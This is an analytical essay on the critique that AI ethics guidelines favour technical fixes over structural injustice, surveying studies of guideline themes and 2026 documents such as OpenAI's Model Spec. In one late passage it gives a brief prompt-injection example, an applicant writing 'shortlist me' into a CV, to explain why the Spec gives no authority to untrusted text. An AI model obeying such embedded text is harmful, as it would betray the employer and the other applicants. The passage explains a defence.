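# The critique that AI ethics favours technical fixes and neglects structural injustice

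## The argument in outline

An AI ethics guideline is a non-binding document in which an organisation, such as a company or public body, sets out the values or principles that developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) should follow. Hundreds of them exist, and most cover the same few themes, including privacy, fairness and accountability. Critics argue that these themes dominate because engineers know how to work on them, and that the unequal social arrangements in which people build and use AI get far less attention.

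A hypothetical hiring model illustrates the critique. Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist applicants from two groups of 1,000 people. The second group had worse schools, so only 250 of its applicants have the skills for the job, compared with 500 in the first. Engineers adjust the model so that its error rates match, and it shortlists 80% of skilled applicants and 10% of unskilled applicants in both groups. The model now satisfies equalized odds, a common fairness metric (a statistic that compares how a system treats groups or individuals). It also shortlists 450 people from the first group and 275 from the second.

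The engineers have achieved something, since a skilled applicant has the same chance in either group, but the schools have not changed. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, and the usual metrics do not necessarily address the causes of discrimination. The human-science articles put more weight on history, structural inequality and power.

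Another metric would not obviously help either. Forcing equal shortlists would redistribute the interviews but leave the schools unchanged for next year's applicants. Another option is to treat similar people similarly, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a measure of similarity may itself reflect past privilege and so reproduce unfairness. If the model compares applicants by the school they attended, two equally able people may not count as similar.

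An employer can fairly reply that it does not run the schools. But many guidelines are meant to cover the ethics of AI as a whole, and the critics ask why such guidelines include so much on error rates and so little on the schools, or on the decision to use a model for hiring at all.

### Who writes the guidelines, and when

In *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of ethics guidelines worldwide, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from research institutions, international bodies, non-profit organisations and professional societies, and a federation of trade unions and a political party contributed one each. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for over a third of the documents, and no African or South American country was represented except through international organisations.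 In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2023) examined 200 documents and again found that companies and governments had issued similar shares, at 24% each.

The documents vary enormously in length. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, counted 75 words in Microsoft's principles and 108,092 in one edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE. Nearly all are soft law, meaning that they create no legal obligation. Corrêa and colleagues put 98% of their sample in this category.

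Most sets of AI ethics principles appeared within a few years. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 88% appeared after 2016, and 129 of the 200 in the later survey date from 2017 to 2019. Jessica Fjeld, the lead author of another such survey, recalls in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she felt she was hearing of a new set every other day.

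Corrêa and colleagues suggest several causes for the boom without testing them. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the Cambridge Analytica affair showed how political advertisers could profile voters from data taken without consent. Research money was also growing, and the industry, facing calls for regulation, quickly wrote its own rules. Some of the principles have since moved into law, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies where legislation covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

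### What the words mean

In the guidelines, privacy roughly means a person's control over what others learn about them. Corrêa and colleagues describe it as a right to choose whether and how much to reveal about oneself, and connect it with anonymity, informed consent and data minimisation (collecting no more than the task needs). Many guidelines discuss data protection and security without defining privacy.

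In AI ethics documents, fairness mainly means that a system does not discriminate and that its makers look for bias and reduce it, so that people are treated properly whatever their race, sex or other sensitive attributes. Jobin and colleagues found that some documents go further and call for a right to challenge decisions and a share in the benefits of AI, and that public bodies in particular raised AI's effect on the labour market.

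Accountability means that those who develop and deploy AI comply with regulators and answer for the effects of their systems. It is the most loosely defined of the three. Jobin and colleagues seldom found a definition, and the documents differ on who is responsible: developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry".

A technical fix is a change to the data, model, code or interface, offered as the remedy for an ethical problem. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) describes the outlook behind such fixes, in which unfair or intrusive outputs are design failures that better design can correct. Matching error rates, as in the hiring example, is one such fix. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person.

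Structural injustice is systematic disadvantage that institutions, rules and many people's ordinary actions produce together, whether or not anyone does wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the idea from the political philosophers Iris Marion Young and Maeve McKeown and warns against tracing such harms only to the acts of individuals. Parents who move to be near a good school and employers who ask for good grades may all be acting reasonably, but together their actions disadvantage the children left in the bad school.

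### How the argument developed

The critique began before most of the guidelines existed. Crawford and Calo (2016) published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature* that October, in the same week as a White House report on AI. They had helped to organise the report's workshops. AI systems were already being used in hospitals and courtrooms and to help employers decide whom to hire, yet researchers had no agreed way to assess the systems' lasting effects on people.

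Crawford and Calo reviewed the three usual responses: complying with the law and industry practice, designing systems around the values of likely users, and discussing thought experiments such as whether a driverless car should kill one person to save five. They judged all three valuable but insufficient, even together. Design methods, for instance, tend to start from the assumption that the system will go ahead, so they give little help in deciding whether to build it. Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would examine effects on all parties at every stage from conception to regulation. Its first task would be to find out how unequal access to information, wealth and basic services shapes the data on which AI systems train.

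In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark applied this kind of criticism to the ethics documents themselves. They examined seven public statements, issued between December 2015 and May 2018, for assumptions about what counts as the problem, who may solve it and which remedies are considered. They found that the statements did not give business decisions the same ethical scrutiny as design decisions, and often lacked the explicit commitment to social justice found in critical research on technology.

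Hagendorff then compared 22 guidelines and observed that the most common themes were those for which engineers had developed technical fixes or could develop them. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) similarly distinguished technical improvements and better regulation from a structural approach, and *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) extended the criticism to papers at two leading AI ethics conferences. The target of the criticism has therefore shifted from research on working systems to public statements, then to guidelines and then to academic papers, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

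### Five claims and the evidence they need

Critics usually present the argument whole, but it contains five claims, and a reader could accept some and reject the rest:

1. Guidelines concentrate on a few themes.
2. These are the themes with technical fixes.
3. Tractability or interest explains the selection, and importance does not. (A tractable theme is one that engineers can measure and then improve on the measure.)
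4. What the guidelines omit is largely structural.
5. The omission does harm, because it makes systems look acceptable that people should question.

Counting can settle whether guidelines concentrate on a few themes if there are clear rules for choosing documents and recognising themes. Hagendorff left out texts in languages other than English and most company policies, and except in very short documents he counted a theme only where at least a paragraph discussed it. Jobin and colleagues included a wider range of documents. Fairness, privacy and some form of accountability rank high in both surveys, which is more persuasive than either count alone. However, the "justice and fairness" category in the larger survey covers equality, redress and distribution as well as bias, so a high count for it doesn't show how many documents treat fairness as a matter of statistics.

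To show that the popular themes are the fixable ones, someone would have to rate how fixable every theme is, including the rare ones and preferably without knowing which were rare, and then compare the ratings with how often each theme appears in the guidelines. Listing the tools that exist for the popular themes is not enough. Hagendorff offers looser evidence, pointing to research on explainable and privacy-preserving AI and to the toolkits that technology companies offer for reducing bias. Some themes fit his pattern badly. Accountability, as the guidelines use the word, is largely about who answers to whom, and software cannot make anyone answer, although it can keep the records. The common good and well-being have no obvious fix, yet the heading they shared with sustainability in his table came up as often as safety.

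The claim about why guidelines favour certain themes is the hardest to establish, because it is causal and has plausible rivals. Guideline writers may have chosen the themes they thought most important, copied earlier guidelines, or responded to the news. The COMPAS story would by itself have drawn attention to fairness, and Cambridge Analytica to privacy. Drafts and interviews with the writers would help to separate these possibilities, as would checking whether a theme entered the guidelines before or after a fix for it became available. Comparing organisations with different interests is another test. In Corrêa and colleagues' sample, companies mentioned reliability most and civil-society organisations mentioned fairness most, so commercial interest can hardly be the whole reason for fairness's prominence. Anyone who says that importance did not drive the selection also needs an independent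 standard of importance, such as how many people a problem affects and how badly, and people will disagree about that standard.

Whether the omissions are largely structural depends on who lists the topics that guidelines could have included, because a critic who looks only for structural topics will find only structural omissions. Hagendorff's list is mixed. It includes the low-paid workers who label training data, the energy that AI consumes and the corporate funding of university research, all of which are structural on most readings. It also includes robot ethics, machine consciousness and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of task), which are not obviously structural. A fair test would classify every item on a list compiled by someone other than the critic.

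The claim of harm needs evidence about what people do, which reading guidelines can't provide. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* describes how "debiasing" a dataset can create the illusion that a problem is solved and discourage work on its causes. To show that this happens, researchers would need cases in which a good fairness score led an organisation to buy or keep a system it would otherwise have rejected, or experiments in which people judged the same system with and without the score. Measuring fairness could also encourage work on the causes. For example, a manager who sees 450 names on one shortlist and 275 on the other may start asking about schools. The guideline writers' motives matter little here, since a selection made for good reasons could mislead people just as well.

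### Three criticisms that are easily confused with this one

Much writing on AI ethics conflates this critique with three others, and Hagendorff's article contains all four. One way to distinguish them is to imagine fixing the fault that one critique identifies and see which of the others still apply.

The most familiar complaint is that nobody enforces guidelines. Hagendorff reports an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven work-related ethical scenarios. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, and some did not. The two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference on any scenario. Binding law might solve the enforcement problem, but a law that required the employer in the hiring example to equalise its error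 rates would not change the applicants' schooling, and it would give legal force to the narrow selection of themes.

Vagueness is a different fault, and the usual remedy is close to what critics of technical fixes fear. Jobin and colleagues found that documents that agree on a principle often disagree about what it means and how to carry it out, a difficulty that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, following the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, calls the "principles problem". Engineers can make the principle precise by replacing "fairness" with equalized odds, but then the aspects of fairness that the formula leaves out are no longer considered.

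Some critics also suspect that companies do not mean what they write. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) argues that guidelines without adequate governance mechanisms add to worries about whitewashing. Insincerity would support the claim that companies' interests explain which problems are selected, but the critique does not depend on it, because sincere engineers may also choose the problems they know how to solve. One of the seven statements that Greene and colleagues read, the Toronto Declaration, came from human rights organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, that had no AI systems to sell. It came closer than the other six to suggesting that some systems should not exist, but it still asked companies only to "consider" holding back a system whose risk of discrimination was too high or impossible to reduce.

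## Which themes guidelines include and omit

Researchers have mostly read guidelines and counted the themes in them to find out whether a few themes dominate and whether those are the ones with technical fixes. Their counts agree fairly well on the common themes and much less on the rare ones. How often a theme appears is less closely linked to whether it has a technical fix than the critique suggests. Most of the documents in these studies date from 2019 or earlier, so the results mainly describe the first wave of guidelines.

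### Hagendorff's 22 guidelines

Hagendorff wanted documents that tried to cover the whole of AI ethics. He ran searches such as "AI ethics" and "AI principles" on six search engines and databases, opened the first 25 results and checked the references for more. He took three more documents from an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch. He excluded texts that were more than five years old or about a single country, but kept one each from the European Commission, the Obama administration and Beijing because he regarded the EU, the US and China as the three AI "superpowers". He also made exceptions for a few company principles that the press had made well known, such as Google's and IBM's. The sample consists of prominent documents, so its percentages do not estimate what guidelines in general contain.

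His table has 22 themes.

| Documents (of 22) | Themes |
|---|---|
| 18 | Privacy; fairness, non-discrimination and justice |
| 17 | Accountability |
| 16 | Transparency; safety and cybersecurity; common good, sustainability and well-being |
| 12 | Human oversight, control and auditing |
| 11 | Solidarity, inclusion and social cohesion |
| 10 | Explainability; links between science and policy; legislation and the legal status of AI |
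| 9 | Future of employment and workers' rights |
| 8 | Research funding; public awareness of AI; military and dual use; specific fields such as health |
| 7 | Human autonomy; diversity in the field of AI |
| 4 | Certification of AI products |
| 3 | Protection of whistleblowers |
| 2 | Cultural differences in design; hidden costs, such as data labelling, content moderation and energy |

The top six themes account for 101 of the 220 entries, or 46%. They would account for 27% if the entries were spread evenly across all 22 themes, so the concentration is moderate. The average document covered ten themes. Nine documents discussed jobs or workers' rights.

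The themes at the bottom of the table fit the critique better, as do some topics that Hagendorff looked for outside it. Hardly any guidelines discussed political abuse of AI, such as automated propaganda or election fraud. Only two, the Montréal Declaration from the Université de Montréal and the AI Now Institute's 2019 report, explicitly addressed democratic control of AI systems.

Four of the 22 documents in the table are AI Now reports, and Kate Crawford, who co-wrote the 2016 *Nature* article that began the critique, is among their authors. Counting the critics' own reports as guidelines makes social questions look more common than they are in the other 18 documents. If all four reports are among the nine documents that discuss employment, only five of the other 18 do.

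Hagendorff's grouping of the documents also makes the gap between companies and researchers look smaller than it is. He reports that industry documents covered 9.1 themes on average and scientific ones 10.8. But he counted both editions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* as industry documents, and they cover 14 and 18 themes. The other six industry documents, from companies and their associations, average only 6.8. Removing AI Now from the scientific group lowers that group's average only to 10.

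### Women authors and the ethics of care

Hagendorff links the popularity of certain themes to the sex of the people who write about them. In the 1980s the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that men typically approach moral problems through an ethics of justice, which relies on logic and calculation, while women more often use an ethics of care, which starts from empathy and relationships. Hagendorff interprets accountability, privacy and fairness as reflecting the "male way" of thinking. He found almost no discussion of AI in contexts of care, help, welfare or ecological networks, and thought the guidelines mostly treated AI systems as isolated objects for experts to optimise.

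Women made up 41.7% of the documents' named authors. Excluding the reports from AI Now, which is deliberately led by women, the share was 31.3%. It was lowest, at 7.7%, for the principles of FAT ML, a research community that works on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. These principles concentrate on technical solutions, whereas Hagendorff judged AI Now's reports to be the closest to an ethics of care.

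This evidence is thin. The table gives the sex of authors for only 11 of the 22 documents, and the 7.7% is one woman in a group of 13. The organisations also differ in purpose. An institute that studies the social implications of AI would presumably write about them whoever worked there, and computer scientists who meet to discuss fair algorithms would presumably write about algorithms. The European Commission's guidelines and the Montréal Declaration each had eight women and ten men as authors, but only the declaration explicitly addressed democratic control, so something else must account for that difference.

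It is also unclear whether the guidelines neglect care as thoroughly as Hagendorff says. Sixteen of them mention the theme of common good, sustainability and well-being, and 11 mention the theme of solidarity, inclusion and cohesion. They may mention well-being without treating it the way care ethicists would, but a table of mentions can't show that.

Later data do not help much. *Worldwide AI ethics*, the survey of 200 documents, used first names to infer that 34% of authors were women, but 132 of the documents named no author. A better test would compare groups of authors within one kind of organisation, where purpose varies less.

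### Governments, companies and non-profits

Jobin and colleagues found no principle common to all 84 documents they reviewed. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in only 6.

Some of the differences between Hagendorff's results and those of the larger survey come from how themes were grouped. Solidarity appears in half of Hagendorff's documents and 7% of the larger survey's, but he grouped it with inclusion, which the larger survey counted under justice and fairness. Sustainability appears common in his table because it shares a row with the common good, and rare in the larger survey's because it is grouped with almost nothing else. Neither grouping is wrong, but the larger survey gives more support to the claim that guidelines neglect solidarity.

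Guidelines that share a theme can also propose different remedies. Among the documents that called for transparency, those that suggested technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits.

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) looks for differences between these sectors in 112 documents published between January 2016 and July 2019 and available in English. Two people separately scored each document on 25 topics, and the team spent more than 40 hours reconciling the results. A topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing, and 2 if it had its own section or principle or was developed in some other way. The paper measures breadth by the number of topics present and depth by the average score across all 25. Its category of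 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) includes universities and professional associations.

| Sector | Documents | Average pages | Breadth (of 25) | Depth (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 54 | 39 | 16.6 | 1.02 |
| NGO | 32 | 46 | 15.5 | 1.02 |
| Private | 26 | 14 | 12 | 0.76 |

Private-sector documents cover fewer topics than those from other sectors, which largely explains why they also score lower on depth. An absent topic scores 0, so omitting topics lowers a document's average. When Schiff and colleagues left absent topics out, the averages for all three sectors were between about 1.5 and 1.63, meaning that companies discussed their chosen topics about as fully as the other sectors did.

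Private documents may cover fewer topics partly because they were about a third as long as the others. The scoring partly allowed for length, since a single clear sentence could earn a 2 in a one-page code, but a 14-page document still has less room for additional topics than a 46-page one.

The sectors also had different priorities. Public-sector documents stressed unemployment and economic growth more than inequality or human rights. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, misuse, misinformation and explainability. Companies ranked bias and fairness, transparency, and consent highly, and Schiff and colleagues note that companies could claim to remedy several of these issues with technical fixes.

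That last result ranks topics within private-sector documents. In absolute terms, the private sector did not typically score higher than the other sectors. Fairness ranked high in company documents because companies said less about most other topics, not because they argued for it more strongly than governments and campaigners did.

The emphasis on unemployment counts against the claim that guidelines ignore the economy. Public bodies, which wrote nearly half of the sample, gave prominence to unemployment, a problem that no change to a model would solve. The six topics with the least attention overall were cultural sensitivity, existential threats from advanced AI, psychological effects, misinformation, relations between people, and relations between people and robots. Few of these are structural in the critics' sense, and inequality, which was scored as a separate topic, was not among them.

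Counting guidelines from different sectors together can make a disagreement between sectors look like a general lack of interest. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, compares 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019. Ten of the 14 public documents and nine of the 14 expert ones named freedom as a principle. None of the 12 private ones did, although five mentioned human rights in general. Because only 19 of the 40 documents named freedom, a survey that kept only the principles found in most documents would omit it. Democracy and the rule of law show a similar split, with support from ten public documents, almost half of the expert ones and one company.

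Explainability also appears less often in private documents, however, even though it is one of the most technical ethical themes. It appeared in 13 of the 14 public documents, 12 of the 14 expert ones and only half of the private ones. If companies simply preferred themes engineers can work on, the private figure should have been higher.

### Counts since 2023

Larger samples have mostly confirmed which principles are most common. Corrêa and colleagues sorted the content of 200 documents into 17 principles. The five most common were close to those in the earlier surveys, but included reliability and safety, which appeared in 78% of the documents. Governments mentioned transparency most, in 89.5% of their documents.

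In 2014 transparency was not among the ten most cited principles, but by 2018 it was the most cited. *Worldwide AI ethics* suggests that research on interpreting models was older than research in other areas and had some solid techniques, and that it may be easier to show concern about a problem one has some idea how to solve than about truthfulness or labour rights. This explanation fits the critics' argument, but the survey does not test it.

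Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, considered 730 documents and kept 436. They used software to find words that tend to occur together, rather than reading for themes. The software produced six clusters: two technical, two about law and policy, one about business and one too generic to label. They saw no strong discussion of social justice at this scale. But the method picks out what is statistically central. Gornet and colleagues point out that power struggles do appear in the documents, and that the model leaves them out because they are marginal. The lack of a social justice cluster is therefore weaker evidence of omission than failing to find the theme by reading the documents would be.

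Their results also show how far a count can depend on the choice of words. With keywords taken from the 2019 survey, 78 of the 436 documents (18%) dealt with justice and fairness. With their own list, which included "bias", the share was 48%. The words "fair" or "fairness" appeared in 72% of the documents. Sustainability (159 documents) ranked ahead of privacy (106) and fairness (78) when counted with the 2019 keywords, which reverses the order that Jobin and colleagues had found. Yet the word "privacy" appears in 305 documents.

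The newest count covers a different kind of document, the laws, standards and other texts on AI governance in AGORA, an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted a way of classifying more than 950 of these texts by the risks they cover. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the texts. According to CSET, the researchers had first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

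The current version uses a snapshot of the archive from 23 March 2026, with about 1,000 documents and 24 types of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a document counts as covering a risk well only if it refers to the risk clearly and specifically and describes it in several sentences. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, found that the best-covered risks were security vulnerabilities, governance failures, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered included the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

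This is close to what the critics would predict, and the list of risks was not drawn up to support their case. However, failures of governance are hardly an engineering problem, and discrimination, the critics' standard example of a theme reduced to a technical one, is not among the top five risks. Most of the documents are proposals from the United States government, and the model tended to record coverage wherever a text used the language of governance. The count suggests that the pattern extends to official policy, but it can't show whether voluntary guidelines have changed.

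A 2024 count had a different result. FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* describes a database of published frameworks that list the risks of AI. Of these frameworks, 73% included socioeconomic and environmental harms, slightly more than the 71% that included discrimination and toxicity. The database sorts all risks into only seven categories, so a framework could count towards a category by naming any one of several harms. Even so, people who write lists of risks evidently know about the structural ones, which makes their rarity in policy documents harder to explain by ignorance.

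### Are the popular themes the fixable ones?

Hagendorff named accountability, explainability, privacy, justice, robustness and safety as the values that are easiest to express mathematically. These only partly match the most common themes in his own table. Privacy, fairness, accountability and safety are all near the top, but explainability is lower, although it has its own research field. It appears in 10 documents, while the common good appears in 16.

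Energy is a clearer exception. Engineers can measure a system's electricity use and often reduce it, so the theme is tractable. Yet it falls under hidden costs, a row that only two of the 22 documents discussed, and environmental harm is still among the least-covered risks in the 2026 count. A technical fix therefore does not reliably make a theme popular, even though most popular themes have one.

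Another version of the claim is that attention goes to problems existing institutions can already address. A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, takes this view after scoring a set of governance instruments. It notes that job losses are measurable, but that responding to them would require labour ministries, schools and social safety nets to act together, whereas AI companies already work on aligning AI systems with human intentions. Institutional capacity explains the neglect of some measurable problems better than tractability does, but it doesn't explain the neglect of energy use, which companies could cut by themselves.

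Existing law may also explain why guidelines mention some themes more often than others. Rudschies and colleagues observe that the principles mentioned most often in private-sector documents include several on which legislation already existed, such as privacy, non-discrimination and security. These themes also have technical fixes, so their frequency alone cannot show whether guidelines include them because of existing law or because technical fixes are available.

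Hagendorff's row for fairness also covers justice, so although it looks like the best match, it may include demands that no toolkit for reducing bias would meet. Schiff and colleagues partly avoid this problem by scoring bias and inequality separately, though they sometimes found it hard to tell which a document meant. In their results, bias and fairness is among the five most prominent topics, and inequality is not. This supports the critics better than Hagendorff's row does, because it compares the narrow concern directly with the broad one.

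### What a mention is worth

Agreement between surveys of guidelines is weaker evidence than it appears, because the surveys often cover the same documents. Gornet and colleagues found that 18 of the 21 documents they list for Hagendorff's survey were also in the 2019 survey of 84 documents. Their own corpus includes only documents that at least one earlier study had cited. When fairness ranks near the top in several surveys, some of the same guidelines have therefore been counted more than once.

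Another difficulty is that the table gives a keyword in Microsoft's principles the same weight as a chapter in a longer document. Those principles cover six of Hagendorff's themes in 75 words, while *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how people might abuse AI, covers eight in 34,017 words. The Beijing AI Principles cover 13 themes in 766 words, or about 59 words per theme.

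A mention also does not show what a document recommends. Employment, the structural theme that appears most often in these surveys, is an example. The vast majority of the documents concerned with workers in *Worldwide AI ethics* recommended education and retraining as the answer to technological unemployment. Schiff and colleagues noticed the same tendency in public-sector documents, which gave less attention to more radical reforms of the social safety net. A count would record that all these documents discuss employment, but not that the remedy they favour relies on workers adapting to automation and leaves employers' decisions to automate unexamined.

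## How guidelines define the problem as one of design

A guideline can mention a structural problem and still define it too narrowly. Some guidelines, for example, propose retraining as the response to unemployment. To detect this narrowing, researchers have to examine the documents' assumptions as well as their topics.

Frame analysis is a method from communications research for systematically identifying what a text makes prominent and what it leaves out. Greene and colleagues used a sociological version to study how people come to associate a political issue with particular problems and solutions until the association seems like common sense.

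Their article includes a good example from facial recognition. Researchers had shown that it had difficulty recognising people of colour, especially Black people, and Microsoft promoted its work on accuracy across skin tones as "inclusivity". The technologist Nabil Hassein asked whose interests a system that reliably identified Black people would serve. The sociologist Alondra Nelson warned against confusing inclusion in surveillance with justice. None of them disputed the error rates. Microsoft saw the problem as a system that failed on some faces, whereas Hassein and Nelson worried that better accuracy could make surveillance worse for the communities it had long targeted.

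### Seven statements from 2015 to 2018

Two of the seven statements in the study are the Montréal and Toronto declarations. Three more came from OpenAI, then a non-profit research company; FAT ML, the research community on fair machine learning; and the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The last two came from the Center for Humane Technology, which former technology insiders founded to oppose addictive design, and Axon, a police equipment company formerly called Taser, which had set up an AI ethics board.

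The team used inductive coding, in which researchers develop their categories while reading instead of starting from a fixed list. Greene annotated the statements first, labelling a passage that stressed academic credentials, for instance, as "expertise". The label later covered any decision that required expert knowledge, and Greene divided it into kinds such as technical and legal. Hoffmann and Stark then reviewed the themes and noted where the statements diverged. The team sometimes returned to the coding as a result, and ended with seven themes.

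| Theme | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal concerns, objectively measured | AI affects everyone, and its harms are measurable | FAT ML supports research on bias through "computationally rigorous methods" |
| Expert oversight | Technical and sometimes legal experts should decide | The Partnership on AI separates "Engagement of Experts" from engagement of other stakeholders |
| Values-driven determinism | AI is coming whatever people do, yet human values shape it | The Partnership expects AI to "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market |
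| Design as locus of ethical scrutiny | Ethical questions belong to design more than to business | The Center for Humane Technology attacks a business model but mostly proposes design changes |
| Better building | The remedy for harmful AI is better AI | The Partnership's corporate members undertake to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its disruptions |
| Stakeholder-driven legitimacy | Wide consultation makes a design ethical | Axon's board is to publish reports that show a commitment to transparency |
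| Machine translation | An ethical system makes its workings clear to people | FAT ML asks developers to consider models that people can interpret directly |

The statements differed in whom they included. The Toronto Declaration relied on human rights law as well as technical knowledge, and called for developers to learn that law or employ people who knew it. FAT ML's calls for papers addressed the "machine learning community" in 2014 and 2015, but by 2017 they also invited practitioners from government and civil society. In both cases, though, the people included were still largely experts.

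### Business decisions and the option not to build

The Montréal Declaration is the clearest example of a text that raises a structural problem and then answers a different one. Under the heading of justice, it asked about "the concentration of power and wealth" in a small number of AI companies. That problem might call for stronger competition law, higher taxes or public ownership of computing facilities. But the principle that followed was about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. A company could fully comply with it by improving its models, without becoming any less powerful.

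The Center for Humane Technology took a similar approach. It objected to companies making money by capturing people's attention, but Greene and colleagues found that its proposals were largely about design, and that the industry had already adopted many of them. Facebook began to emphasise "time well spent", and Google put "digital wellness" tools into Android. This evidence is ambiguous, because the companies may have accepted the proposals since they left the business model alone, or the campaign may have persuaded them.

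Greene and colleagues compare the statements to professional codes of ethics, which often detail the duties of individual practitioners without examining the profession or business. Large corporations do most of the work on advanced AI because it needs so much data and capital, so ethics that applies only to designers leaves out the people who decide what those designers work on.

If business decisions are not open to question, ethics becomes a matter of "better building". The Montréal Declaration asked whether an autonomous system should be able to run an abattoir, and the answer could be no, but its principles described the good that AI should do. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told the *Washington Post* that it would be "naive and counterproductive" to say that police shouldn't have the new technologies, and made clear that the ethics board could not veto the company's plans. Greene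 and colleagues recognised only one gesture towards restraint, the Toronto Declaration's cautious wording on discriminatory systems. Even that wording applies to deployment, by which time a company has collected the data and built the model.

The article slightly overstates this point. The Partnership's members also committed to opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, which on its face is a promise not to build some things. The article calls this the Partnership's only red line but still concludes that no statement offered "not building" as an alternative. The promise is weak, though, because it names no technology.

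Seven prominent texts cannot represent the hundreds of guidelines that exist, and the newest dates from May 2018. The following month, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. A sample that ended a few weeks later could have included this much clearer exception.

The method also depends on judgement. One person did the first round of coding, and the article reports no measure of how often a second reader would have applied the same labels, so a reader with different sympathies might have found different themes. Such a reader might also object that a statement written to guide designers will naturally discuss design. That objection mostly does not apply to the Montréal passage, because its writers raised the question of corporate power themselves. The study is less informative about why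 they turned away from it, because Greene and colleagues had no access to the meetings that produced the statements. They acknowledge that their account of why these bodies left out critical researchers is speculation.

### Five documents in force in 2026

Some of the documents now in force are far longer and more specific than the early statements. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, does the same for its model Claude, though *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Google's AI Principles, revised in February 2025, are a short statement about the company's own work. UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, address their recommendations to governments. UNESCO's member states adopted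 theirs in 2021, while the OECD's dates from 2019 and was last updated in 2024.

A demand on a model and a demand on the company that owns it are easy to run together, so the table separates them.

| Document | Asked of the AI system | Asked of companies or governments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Follow human intent, minimise harm, be honest, support human agency, act with care | Keep models out of listed severe harms, such as mass surveillance; keep humanity in control of AI |
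| Anthropic's constitution | Be safe, ethical and helpful; refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic | Explain decisions to Claude and give weight to its possible interests |
| Google's AI Principles | Avoid unfair bias and harmful outcomes | Proceed where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Be proportionate, fair and explainable | Assess environmental impact, prevent abuse of market dominance, protect workers in transition |
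| OECD principles | Be robust, transparent and possible to override | Prepare for changes in the labour market; promote sustainability |

OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around the five values in the table. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change by the need for models to "exercise good judgment" where instructions run out. This frames the problem as one of how a model reasons. The list of risks fits that framing. According to Mowshowitz, the new version recognises manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. None of these covers harm that results from OpenAI's own decisions about what to build or sell. Under the Spec, GPT should flag disagreements with decisions and apply the same care to OpenAI's instructions as to anyone else's, but humans remain in control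 of what happens next.

The Spec also determines whose wishes count. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) gave no authority to quoted or untrusted text, and Mowshowitz reports that this chain of command is fundamentally unchanged. If an employer used GPT to shortlist applicants, the recruiter could instruct it, but the applicants would appear only as text in their CVs. The rule is justified, since applicants could otherwise write "shortlist me" into a CV and have the model obey. But it leaves them dependent on OpenAI's boundaries and on the value of care, which Newsroom America explains includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

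The Spec sets rules for a model's behaviour, so it would be unfair to fault it for omitting everything else, such as limits on the size of data centres. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that model behaviour alone could not mitigate every risk. A better test is whether the companies make comparable commitments about their own conduct.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a future in which a few people control AI, and proposes "democratized access" as the alternative. The company's principles of April 2026, quoted in TokenFeed's *OpenAI publishes principles for a future it is building*, go further and promise to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". TokenFeed notes the irony that OpenAI is one of the few. Access is also a limited remedy, because someone can use ChatGPT every day without having any control over OpenAI. OpenAI responds to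 a concern about who holds power with a proposal about who can use the product, a move similar to the one in the Montréal Declaration.

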